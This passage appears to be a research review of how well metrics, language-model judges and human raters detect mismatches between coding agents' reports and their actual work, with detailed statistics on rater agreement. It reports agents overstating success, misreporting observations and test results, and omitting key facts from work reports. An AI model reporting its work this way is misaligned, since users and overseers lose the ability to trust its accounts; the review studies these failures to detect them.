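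A more basic problem is that 0.94 may not be high for this kind of score. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) explains that these models' embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow region, so even unrelated inputs get a high cosine similarity. The study measures this by averaging the similarity of 10,000 random pairs. Ogenrwot and Businge report no such baseline, though they could get one by pairing each description with the code from a different pull request. Their lowest CodeBERT score for any agent's pull request was 0.72. On the same pairs, a measure based on shared words averaged only 0.12, and neither number means much without a baseline.

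In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) applied three measures to samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so none of these AIDev studies covers current agents.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the description to the commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |
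| Similarity of the commit messages to messages that a model generated from the code | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's rating of the commit messages, out of 10 | 4 | 2 |

The measure in the top row compares the description with the commit messages and never uses the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in both gets a high score. The measure in the middle row depends on the code only through another model's account of it. GPT-4o applied general criteria for good commit messages, so its ratings reflect quality as well as accuracy.

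On whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents are slightly worse than people at writing descriptions that fit the code, while Ogenrwot and Businge find them slightly better. Without labels, nobody can tell which measure is more accurate. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that they had no ground truth for whether a description fits its code, and that their scores may not capture factual correctness.

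Gong and colleagues did test embedding similarity against labels, using a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It flagged 60.0% of all the pull requests. In the labelled sample its precision was 0.08, barely better than the 0.07 expected from random flagging. This result covers only one model at one threshold, but the failure probably has a general cause, because embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. A description of a database lookup in `load_profile` and a patch that returns a blank profile from `load_profile` are about the same thing even though they don't match.

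### Work reports checked against the record

An agent's work report often covers more than the code, including which commands it ran and whether the tests passed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) explains that researchers can check such statements against a log the agent did not write, because the software that runs the agent records every command and edit as it happens.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) labels reports in this way. In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit did not create the tables. The routine discarded every command it was given, because each began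 with a comment.

The cases came from an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, of which they could classify 339.

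| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports "Done", but it pushed its changes to the wrong branch. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The report gives 14 pending tasks when there are ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blames one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The report places a fix in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed. |

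The percentages add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories. Two of the researchers independently coded the claims into eleven subtypes, with an average kappa of 0.757 (range 0.655 to 0.934).

Some of the overstated claims are mismatches between a description and its code. One agent reported that a function filters out certain sessions before displaying the rest. The agent had written the filter, and its tests passed, but under one condition the program returned early and never collected the list the filter needed. A location-overlap metric would also miss this error. In other cases, the code matches its description and the false statement is about something else, such as where the agent sent its changes.

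"Unfaithful" is also a broader label than "false". It covers claims that the record contradicts and claims that go beyond what the record establishes. If an agent declares a cause without evidence, the claim is unfaithful even if it later turns out to be correct.

### How common unfaithful reports are, and how well a detector finds them

A set containing only admitted errors can't show how often reports are wrong, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports in scope, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

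This figure is about twenty times the 1.7% for pull requests, but the two measure different things. A report counts as unfaithful if even one of its claims is unfaithful, and reports contain about six checkable claims on average. About 21% of individual claims are unfaithful. The annotators also checked each report against the full log, while most pull requests got only an automatic score that doesn't measure whether statements are true.

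FaithDetector, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was tested on the labels from this random sample. It takes a report and the log of the work that preceded it, lists the checkable claims and looks for evidence on each one, guided by the four categories above. The baseline is the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The comparison covers 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are again calculated from the published rates.

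| Method | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | Specificity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 63 | 1,830 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 | 195 | 1,794 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

FaithDetector missed about a third as many unfaithful claims as the baseline and raised about half as many false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the baseline missed. One of its false alarms concerned a file that a standard installation command creates automatically. The annotators accepted the agent's statement that the command had created the file, but FaithDetector required a separate check that it existed.

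These scores are high for such a task, and several features of the test may have raised them. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The team that wrote the labels also designed the detector around its own categories, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The test leaves out claims that the annotators could not resolve, which are probably the hardest. Recall was measured only on claims extracted from the reports, so a claim that both the annotators and the detector overlooked does not count as a miss. The same limit applies to the false claims in private reasoning that Wang, Huang and colleagues counted.

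### Reports that are true but leave things out

A report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true, and a metric that checks only those statements cannot detect this. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model 4,799 questions about agents' work on 37 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model answered 92.7% correctly when given the full record of the work, but 52.0% when given only the agent's reports. In one Django task, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some users, but its reports never conveyed this. Two annotators examined 195 of the facts that readers could not recover from the reports. They estimated that over half (55.4% and 59.2%) had been mentioned with too little detail and that fewer (42.1% and 33.7%) had not been mentioned at all. Their kappas were about 0.63 for whether the report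 mentioned a fact and 0.64 for whether it gave enough detail. The 52.0% is not a failure rate, because the same model wrote the questions from the full record and a report is not expected to answer them all. But on a subset of questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, accuracy was still 36 percentage points lower with only the reports.

### How few of the labels concern a cause

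Only 25 of the 339 classified claims in the work-report study (7.4%) are unsupported statements about what caused something. The rest mostly concern completion, scope, test results or where the agent made its changes. In the pull request study, the three most common types make up 86% of the cases, and all three concern which changes the agent made or how fully the description covers them, so at most about 14% of the cases could be mainly about a cause.

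The share of causal claims is low partly because of how the cases were found. A user who clicks a button and sees nothing happen knows that "Done" was wrong, but few users can tell that an agent has blamed the wrong component, particularly if the fix works. The work-report set also includes only errors that the agent admitted. The 7.4% figure may therefore understate how common false causes are in agents' reports, and Yang and colleagues do not break down the random sample by category.

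Tang and colleagues' annotations include more diagnoses. In 11.6% of their episodes, or about 1,860, the agent misread the code base or the state of the system, often by settling too quickly on a plausible cause. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with experts on the type of problem in 84% of a sample of 100. Like the labels for the 25 causal claims, these record whether the diagnosis was wrong or unsupported, not whether the fix matched the diagnosis.

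*Below the Stopwatch* (2026) comes closer to testing a causal claim against the code. It examines pull requests in which agents claim to make a program faster by a particular mechanism, such as reading less data from disk. The study runs each program before and after the change and checks whether the operating system signals for that mechanism also change. One Copilot pull request did make its program faster, but not by the mechanism Copilot described.

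Among the pull requests whose code ran faster, the operating-system signals for a claimed mechanism moved 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for mechanisms the pull request had not claimed. The check therefore gives some evidence about whether an explanation is right, but a moving signal is weak confirmation because signals often move for other reasons. The check also requires a program that runs under a realistic workload, and an agent wrote a usable one for 91 of the 150 pull requests in the first batch.

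## Language-model judges compared with human labels

The studies below measured how often a language-model judge agrees with people about whether a patch is valid, an explanation is good, or a report describes a known bug. The people in these studies did not judge whether an agent's patch follows the agent's own diagnosis, and each agreement figure holds only for the question they answered.

### Patches judged with a written rubric

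Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested a judge on bugs that sanitizers had reported in Google's own code. Sanitizers are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading memory before it has been set. A repair agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs. The researchers sampled up to three patches per bug from those that made the failing test pass, which left 115 patches for 48 bugs.

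In a pilot with 52 patches, three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a valid fix must do, and then labelled the patches as valid or invalid. Without shared rules, they agreed poorly (Fleiss's kappa 0.31). They differed over the root cause, whether to accept unnecessary changes, and requirements such as coding style. When two raters used the same rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one rater labelled the same patches with two different rubrics, it was only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement came from the rubrics.

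For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the developer fix to draft a rubric for each bug, with the root cause, the requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. They removed requirements that a correct fix did not need in 31 drafts, loosened requirements that fitted only the developer fix in 10, and corrected errors, including wrong root causes, in 9.

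Three researchers then labelled each patch using the edited rubric. All three agreed on 81 of the 115 patches (Krippendorff's alpha 0.60), and they settled the other 34 by discussion. The average kappa between a single rater and the final consensus was 0.76, but this is inflated because each rater helped to form the consensus. The judge, which had no part in forming it, had a kappa of 0.57 with the consensus. An outside person using the same rubric would probably have scored between 0.60 and 0.76, so the judge was a little less reliable than one careful rater.

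The table shows how the judge performed when given different information. By consensus, 71 patches were invalid and 44 were valid. The counts are recalculated from the published rates.

| What the judge received | Accuracy | Kappa | Invalid patches rejected (of 71) | Valid patches accepted (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.78 | 0.57 | 49 | 41 |
| Draft rubric | 0.70 | 0.38 | 52 | 29 |
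| Draft rubric without the fixed headings | 0.62 | 0.29 | 36 | 36 |
| Developer fix, no rubric | 0.69 | 0.39 | 42 | 37 |

Rejecting every patch would give an accuracy of 0.62, the same as the judge with the loosest rubric. The gain from editing the rubrics came from sound patches that differed from the developer fix, which the draft rubrics had led the judge to reject. With the edited rubrics, the judge rejected three fewer bad patches than with the drafts. Every condition gave the judge the developer fix or a rubric drawn from it, so the study doesn't show how a judge performs without either.

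The judge agreed with the human consensus on 71 of the 81 patches where raters were unanimous (kappa 0.75), but on only 19 of the 34 where they disagreed. Of its 25 disagreements with the consensus, 10 came from a requirement it overlooked, 9 from unnecessary changes and 6 from an ambiguous rubric. Unnecessary changes had also divided the human raters on 9 patches. Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. Labels for diagnosis–fix pairs need a similar rule, although raters would still have to decide whether an edit such as an updated caller is part of what the diagnosis calls for.

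The "invalid" label also covers much more than failure to fix the root cause, so a patch could carry out its diagnosis exactly and still be labeled invalid. The judge rejected 219 of all 504 patches that passed the reproduction test. Its stated reason was failure to address the root cause in 26.6% of these rejections and violation of some other requirement, often one of style or design, in 60.6%.

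*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, a study of crashes in operating-system kernels, reports a judge with about 90% accuracy and an F1 of 83% against researchers' manual comparisons of agents' patches. The two studies used different bugs and labels, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the kernel judge is better.

### Explanations of why a test fails

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) compared language-model judges with people on written explanations of bugs. They translated Defects4J bugs from Java to Python and had GPT-5 mini explain eight of them three times each, which gave 24 explanations. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, saw a short description of the true root cause and marked each explanation as pass or fail on four criteria. GPT-5 mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then judged the same explanations. The table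 averages the results over these three judges.

| Criterion | Judge gives the same label as a participant | Participants' labels that are "pass" | Judges' labels that are "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the right problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74.3% | 78.1% | 93.4% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% | 90.3% |

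Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges can reliably replace people on the first three criteria, where agreement is high, but not on brevity. However, a program that always answered "pass" would agree with the participants more often than the judges did on all four criteria. Correcting for chance removes nearly all of the apparent agreement. Kappa, calculated from the published rates for each judge and criterion, is between −0.02 and 0.16.

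The likely reason is that the set contains hardly any bad explanations. For the first three criteria, the average share of votes on the larger side exactly equals the average share of passes, which can happen only if at least half of the participants passed every explanation. The judges may be able to recognise a false cause, but this set can barely test that.

Another part of the study gives some indirect evidence that they can. The researchers varied the information a model had when explaining a bug, which produced a wider range of explanations. They then had the model repair the bug with the explanation in its prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with three kinds of information, 89.1% of the repairs passed when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34.1% when it scored in the bottom quarter and 50.0% when there was no explanation. The scores therefore give some indication of how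 useful an explanation is. However, the same model wrote, judged and used the explanations, and an easy bug could lead to both a high score and a successful repair.

*Solver to System* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an agent reaches the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. In 20 cases, an agent had correctly called a program for solving differential equations invalid. An expert and a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately checked whether the agent's justification named a real defect and whether it made false claims about the code. They disagreed about false claims in two cases, and both times the judge reported one where the expert did not. Because only one expert checked the cases, it is unknown whether a second would have agreed with the judge.

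### Reports matched to known vulnerabilities

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) make a comparison closer to that between a diagnosis and a patch. They tested five tools on 50 functions that developers had recently patched. Each tool reads a function and lists possible security flaws, with an explanation of each. GPT-5.4 judged whether each explanation described the flaw that the developers had fixed, with access to the published description of the vulnerability, the developers' commit message and their patch.

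One of the functions, which logs users in, returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password so that an attacker can't find out who has an account. But it runs a slow password calculation only when the user exists, so the delay reveals which accounts exist. A finding matches only if it identifies this timing difference. A reasonable complaint about another weakness in the login code doesn't count.

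Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two, the judge had rejected a true match. Liu and Böhme also checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one false match.

The judge agreed with the students on 48 of 50 findings, but this is less impressive than it looks because most findings in the study are not matches. The five tools produced 912 findings and identified the known flaw 122 times. A random sample of 50 would therefore contain about seven matches that the judge accepted, plus the two it missed, so a program that rejected every finding would have agreed with the students on about 41. On these rough counts, the judge's kappa is still about 0.85, but it missed two of about nine true matches.

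The label resembles a diagnosis–fix label because it records whether an explanation and a patch concern the same fault, but the judge's task was probably easier. The vulnerability description and the commit message both describe the flaw in words, so the judge could compare the two texts without working out what the patch meant. The false matches it had to reject also mostly described a different flaw, like the diagnoses exchanged between bugs in the Chart-24 example. When an agent's fix departs from its own diagnosis, the two are usually much more closely related.

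### Two patches for the same bug

In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether two patches would produce the same test results, rather than comparing a patch with a text. The labels came from running the tests, so they record behaviour under those tests, not human opinion. The model could read the tests and explore the repository, but it could not run the project's code.

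Researchers built a set of 170 difficult patch pairs from SWE-bench Verified, including patches that look alike but differ in whether they solve the task. With an ordinary prompt, the language-model judge was right on 78.2% of the pairs. A second prompt gave it a template that required it, for each patch, to write down what the patch changes, trace every relevant test through the code and predict the result. If it decided that the patches differed, it also had to name a test that would show the difference. With the template, accuracy rose to 88.8%, and the judge took 2.8 times as many steps.

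In one pair from Django, both patches are meant to print a year as two digits. One of them calls `format()`. With the ordinary prompt, the judge mistook this for Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, the judge looked up the definition. Django's file defines its own `format()`, which expects a date, so the patch that calls it crashes.

The published rates imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. In the results below, "positive" means a pair that is not equivalent.

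| Prompt | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Specificity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 22 | 15 | 78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Template | 58 | 7 | 12 | 93 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With the template, the judge raised 15 fewer false alarms but found only three more real differences. About half of the remaining errors were missed differences, typically because the judge had not traced every path through the code. In a related experiment, it guessed what outside libraries do from their function names, and sometimes identified a difference but dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

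That experiment compared 200 randomly chosen patches with the developer fix, half of them correct and half incorrect.

| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explore the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explore the repository and fill in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

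Repository access alone raised Sonnet's score by 4.5 percentage points and Opus's by only one. The template added another 6 or 7 points. A simple measure of text similarity reached 73%, although its threshold was chosen on the same patches, which favours it.

This method can't be applied directly to a diagnosis, because a diagnosis usually allows many different patches. A model could write a patch from the diagnosis and compare it with the agent's, but any difference between the two would then look like a mismatch, even if both patches followed the diagnosis.

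### Judges that agree with one another

Language-model judges are often more consistent than people, which can make them look more accurate than they are, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Porbeck and colleagues had each judge assess 12 times whether each explanation identified the right problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each gave the same answer all 12 times for 22 of the 24 explanations, while the 12 human participants were unanimous on only 10.

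Agreement between different models is better evidence, though they can make the same mistakes. On CodeFuse-CommitEval, all six models accepted the same 1,272 altered commit messages, so a majority vote would have missed them all.

A judge's error rate can also change when the agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess patches that 35 versions of one simple agent had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges did not see the developers' fixes. They accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable, and the same pattern appeared with a second agent, OpenHands. Researchers sometimes measure a judge's errors on one version of an agent and use them to correct the judge's verdicts on the next. In this study, that correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

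The labels in this study are test results, and humans have not yet reviewed the patches. Some of the "failed" patches from strong agents may be sound repairs that an overly strict test rejected, in which case the judges were right to accept them. Even so, a consistency judge that does well on explanations from an old model such as Code Llama could do worse on those from a current agent, whose mistakes are harder to see.

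Li also tested whether an agent's account of its work misleads the judge, by randomly showing or hiding the agent's final message. The message had no detectable effect on how often the judge accepted failed patches. This is only mildly reassuring for a consistency judge, which has to read what the agent wrote, because Li's judge was assessing the patch alone and could ignore the message.

### How RETRACE compares a patch with its reasoning

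RETRACE, the tool that Li and colleagues built to catch implementation and reasoning discrepancies, is one of the few judges that check a patch against the reasoning behind it. After an agent has written a patch, the tool works as follows:

1. **Reconstruct the reasoning.** A model reads the bug report and the log of the agent's work, without the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent relied on, the steps of its reasoning and the repair it intended.
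2. **Reconstruct the problem.** The model reads the patch and the parts of the log needed to understand it, without the bug report. It then describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. **Compare the problem with the bug report.** The verdict is "same", "partial" or "different", with a list of the points on which the two descriptions agree or conflict.
4. **Compare the patch with the reasoning.** The model checks whether the patch makes the intended repair, covers the intended cases and stays within the intended scope.
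5. **Decide what to do.** The tool submits the patch or tells the agent to revise the patch, the reasoning or both. After a revision, it repeats the checks until the patch passes or the allowed number of revisions runs out.

Suppose someone files a bug report that some registered users of the web shop see a crash instead of a greeting with their name. The agent reasons that `load_profile` should read the database, but its patch makes `greeting` return a plain "Hello". In step 2, the model might describe the problem as "the greeting crashes when a user has no profile". This covers the crash but not the missing name, so the verdict in step 3 should be "partial". In step 4, the model should identify an implementation discrepancy, because the patch never touches the database.

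If the agent had wrongly blamed `greeting` from the start, step 3 would give the same verdict, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. But step 4 should find that the patch does what the agent intended. Only step 4 tests for a diagnosis–fix mismatch, and a dataset could use its verdict without those of the other steps.

Step 2 withholds the bug report because a judge that has read it may see in the patch what the report led it to expect. The procedure guards less against misreading the agent's reasoning, because Step 4 uses the model's reconstruction of it, which may be more coherent than the agent's own words. If the reconstruction fills a gap or drops a contradiction, the verdict applies to a diagnosis that differs from the agent's.

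Li and colleagues evaluated RETRACE by how many tasks the agent solved, not by checking its mismatch verdicts against labels. On SWE-bench Verified, RETRACE raised the number solved from 281 to 316 with GPT-5 mini and from 379 to 397 with MiniMax M2.5. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model reviews its patch against the bug report, used a similar amount of computation but lowered the totals to 274 and 370, which suggests that RETRACE's reconstructions helped. With OpenHands and GPT-5 mini, however, Self-Refine raised the number solved from 45 to 64 of 120 tasks and RETRACE raised it to 68, so most of the gain there came from having a second review of any kind.

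The number of solved tasks is weak evidence of whether the verdicts were right. The agent may still pass after the tool wrongly reports a mismatch, because it can look again and leave the code alone, and a missed mismatch doesn't change the count if the patch passes the tests. A removal experiment on 120 tasks has the same limit. The agent solved 60 tasks without the tool, 68 with either reconstruction alone and 73 with everything, but the researchers ran each setup once and did not test step 4 by itself. To validate the verdicts, they could save the tool's first verdict on each patch, before any revision, and have raters label the same patches without seeing that verdict.

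The same model writes and checks the patch, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding. Li and colleagues suggest using a different model as the checker, but Tung and colleagues warn that an outside verifier can produce false contradictions.

### What a judge lacks when it has only a diagnosis and a patch

Clear criteria made the largest measured difference in these studies. The edited rubric raised the Google judge's kappa from 0.38 to 0.57, and the template halved the errors on the 170 patch pairs. Agreement is also high when a judge only has to choose from a fixed list. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 sorted 10,254 steps by coding agents into types of action, such as creating a file or modifying one. Its kappa with three human annotators ranged from 0.881 to 0.984. A judge can often tell the type of action directly from the command, but deciding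 whether a change carries out a diagnosis takes more interpretation.

A diagnosis–fix pair comes without a rubric, but someone could write one from the diagnosis before seeing the patch. For the web shop, it might require that `load_profile` read the database when the cache has no record and that nothing else change. At Google, people edited one rubric per bug, and the judge reused it for every patch. But each agent gives its own diagnosis, so a consistency judge would need a new rubric for every pair, and nobody would edit them in ordinary use. The results with unedited drafts are therefore the more realistic guide, although a rubric written from a diagnosis should at least not require the details of one particular fix.

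In ordinary use, the bug is still open, so there is no developer fix to give the judge. This matters less for a consistency judge than for a correctness judge, because a consistency judge checks the proposed fix against the diagnosis. A developer fix could even cause errors, because a judge given the true cause may flag a pair as mismatched when the diagnosis is false, even though the proposed fix matches it.

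Repository access is the easiest of the three to supply, because the agent already has the code. A judge needs it for cases like Django's `format`, where the meaning of a changed line depends on a definition elsewhere. A judge can't check such cases if the labelled set stores only the diagnosis and the changed lines, so the set should also record the exact version of the repository the agent worked on.

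## How rater disagreement and class balance change a metric's score

A metric's score depends on the labelled set as well as the metric. If raters mislabel some pairs, even a perfect metric appears to make mistakes. A metric that looks precise on a set where half the pairs are mismatched may raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where mismatches are rare.

### How far raters agreed

The table below gives agreement figures for the labelled sets and for four studies of related labels. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues asked professional developers whether patches from early repair tools were equivalent to the developer fixes. *HaPy-Bug* (2025) labels individual lines in Python bug fixes. *TerraProbe* (2026) classifies deceptive fixes in Terraform, a language for configuring cloud services. *VeeReview* (2026) examines whether the checks in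 a pull request match the work they are meant to verify. In the table, κ is Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa and α is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Source | What the raters judged | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Whether a description fits its pull request | 600 pull requests | κ 0.89 |
| *VeeReview* | Whether checks match the work | 25 pull requests | κ 0.15 |
| Yang and colleagues | Type of unfaithful claim | 339 classified claims | κ 0.76 (average) |
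| Tung and colleagues | Whether an explanation is correct | 1,756 explanations | κ 0.78 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Nine questions about each explanation | 72 explanations | κ 0.48 |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Which claims are false | 45 false claims | κ 0.88 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which functions are faulty | 51 bugs | α 0.87 |
| *HaPy-Bug* | Role of each line in a bug fix | Lines from three sets of fixes | κ 0.82–0.84 |
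| Cai and colleagues | Type of fault in a patch | 812 patches | κ 0.82 |
| *TerraProbe* | Type of deceptive fix | 30 cases | κ 0.78 (average) |
| Wang, Basque and colleagues | Root-cause or symptom fix | 305 patches | κ 0.57 (Codex), 0.62 (Kumushi) |
| Le and colleagues | Whether a patch is equivalent to the developer fix | 189 patches | κ 0.69, α 0.73 |
| Shi, Wei and colleagues | Whether a patch is valid, using the raters' own rubrics | 52 patches | κ 0.31 |
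| | The same, using shared rubrics | 52 patches | κ 0.66 |
| | The same, in the main study | 115 patches | α 0.60 |

None of these figures measures how well raters agree on whether an agent's patch follows the agent's own diagnosis. The values also can't be ranked directly, so they don't show, for instance, that people judge pull request descriptions more reliably than root-cause fixes.

One reason is that raters had different amounts of guidance. In the pilot by Shi, Wei and colleagues, three new raters who used the same agreed rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the raters who had each written their own. The annotators of *HaPy-Bug* revised labels that a program had suggested, and they had to change the labels of at most about 6% of the lines in a fix. They may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions.

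Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. Le and colleagues got 0.69 and 0.73 from the same ratings, at least partly because they counted "I don't know" as a third answer when computing kappa but left it out when computing alpha.

### The same agreement, different kappas

Class balance is the share of items with each label. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of pairs and their labels have the same class balance. The table shows how kappa changes as one label becomes more common. The last column shows how often one rater uses the rarer label when the other does.

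| Share of the more common label | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 25% |

Kappa can fall below zero even when most raters agree. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five language models labeled prompts as requests for code or for knowledge. In one collection of 160 prompts, the consensus was always "code" and the average agreement was 0.85. If at most one model dissented on each prompt, kappa would be about −0.08.

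A low kappa still matters when the classes are imbalanced, although researchers sometimes dismiss it as a side effect of class balance. The last column shows that when 85% of the labels are the same, a second rater confirms the rarer label only half the time. Mismatches are the rarer class in agents' ordinary work, so overall agreement could be high even if the labels are unreliable for the pairs a metric is meant to find. Reporting agreement separately for each label would reveal this.

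### Authors' labels against independent raters

Researchers who build a repair tool often decide for themselves which of its patches are correct. Le and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are. They recruited 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches, which had been generated by eight tools and already labelled by three research groups. Each patch went to five of the developers, who compared it with the developer fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

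All five developers agreed on 118 patches, and the authors' labels matched theirs on 105 of these (89.0%). *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that the authors had answered "unknown" in 7 of the 13 mismatches, so they contradicted the developers on only six of these patches. On the 187 patches with a majority verdict, the authors' labels matched it 88.8% of the time.

In all six contradictions, the authors accepted a patch that every developer rejected. The authors had called 29 of the 118 patches correct, so about one in five of their "correct" labels was wrong by the developers' standard. The overall figure of 89% doesn't show this because 95 of the 118 patches were incorrect and the authors seldom accepted an incorrect one.

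Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them how the others had answered. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreements are mistakes that a second look can correct.

No newer study appears to repeat this comparison between authors and independent raters. The nearest recent estimate comes from Shi, Wei and colleagues, whose three raters were unanimous on 70.4% of patches, compared with 62.4% for the five developers in 2018. Three people reach unanimity more easily than five, so the higher figure doesn't show that raters have improved. Alpha was lower in the newer study, at 0.60 compared with 0.73.

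### What wrong labels do to a score

An error rate of 10% is therefore a reasonable assumption for a worked example. If labels are wrong at random on a share *e* of a balanced set, and a metric is right on a share *a*, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect metric has a measured accuracy of 90%. A metric that is right 90% of the time agrees with the label when both are right (81% of pairs) and when both are wrong (1%), so its measured accuracy is 82%. Label errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 8. The perfect metric's MCC falls from 1 to 0.80, and the imperfect metric's falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

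Label errors distort a metric's score more when mismatches are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are mismatched and raters mislabel 10% of each class. They correctly label 45 mismatches but call 95 matched pairs mismatched. Only 45 of the 140 pairs labelled as mismatches are real, so a perfect metric would have a measured recall of 0.32.

Rater agreement gives a rough estimate of the raters' error rate. If two raters each mislabel a share *e* of items, and their errors are independent, they agree on (1 − *e*)² + *e*² of the items. In the study by Wang, Basque and colleagues, raw agreement on Codex's patches was 0.81, which implies that each rater was wrong on about 11% of them. A majority vote among three such raters would be wrong on 3% to 4%.

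This estimate is probably too optimistic, because raters don't err independently. In the 2018 study, developers took longer over patches where their majority label differed from the authors' label. Mistakes therefore seem to cluster on hard patches, where most raters can be wrong at once.

### When the metric and the raters make the same mistakes

The calculation above also assumes that the metric's errors are unrelated to the raters'. If the metric and the raters are each wrong on 10% of a balanced set, the metric's true accuracy is 90%, but its measured accuracy depends on how much their errors overlap.

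| Overlap between the errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| As much as chance would produce | 82% |
| Complete | 100% |

With complete overlap, the flawed metric scores 100% and a perfect one only 90%. Researchers who chose the higher-scoring metric would therefore choose the worse one. This risk is greatest when the labels and the metric draw on the same evidence, for example when annotators see test results while labelling a dataset that will later be used to validate a test-based metric.

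Patches that are hard for people to judge also seem to be hard for language-model judges. In the study by Shi, Wei and colleagues, the raters rejected 71 patches by consensus. The judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 25 on which the raters had initially disagreed, but only 8 of the other 46. All 22 count as errors against the consensus, but if the reference had been a single rater who also accepted some of the disputed patches, the judge would have scored better on those patches without being any more accurate.

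Tests can supplement human labels because they catch different mistakes. Le and colleagues ran two test generators, which together exposed 51 of the 152 patches that a majority of developers considered incorrect. That is far too few for generated tests to replace human labels, but the authors had labelled four of the 51 as correct or unknown. The developers had spent about as long on the 51 as on the rest, so the tests did not simply catch the patches that people found hard.

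The choice of rater can reverse a conclusion. *VeeReview* compared an automatic tool with labels that raters had settled by discussion. The tool missed matches more often in people's pull requests (38%) than in agents' (23%), which would make agents look better than they were. When the tool was compared with one rater's original labels instead, it missed matches more often in agents' pull requests. The study had set a minimum kappa of 0.61 in advance but reached only 0.154.

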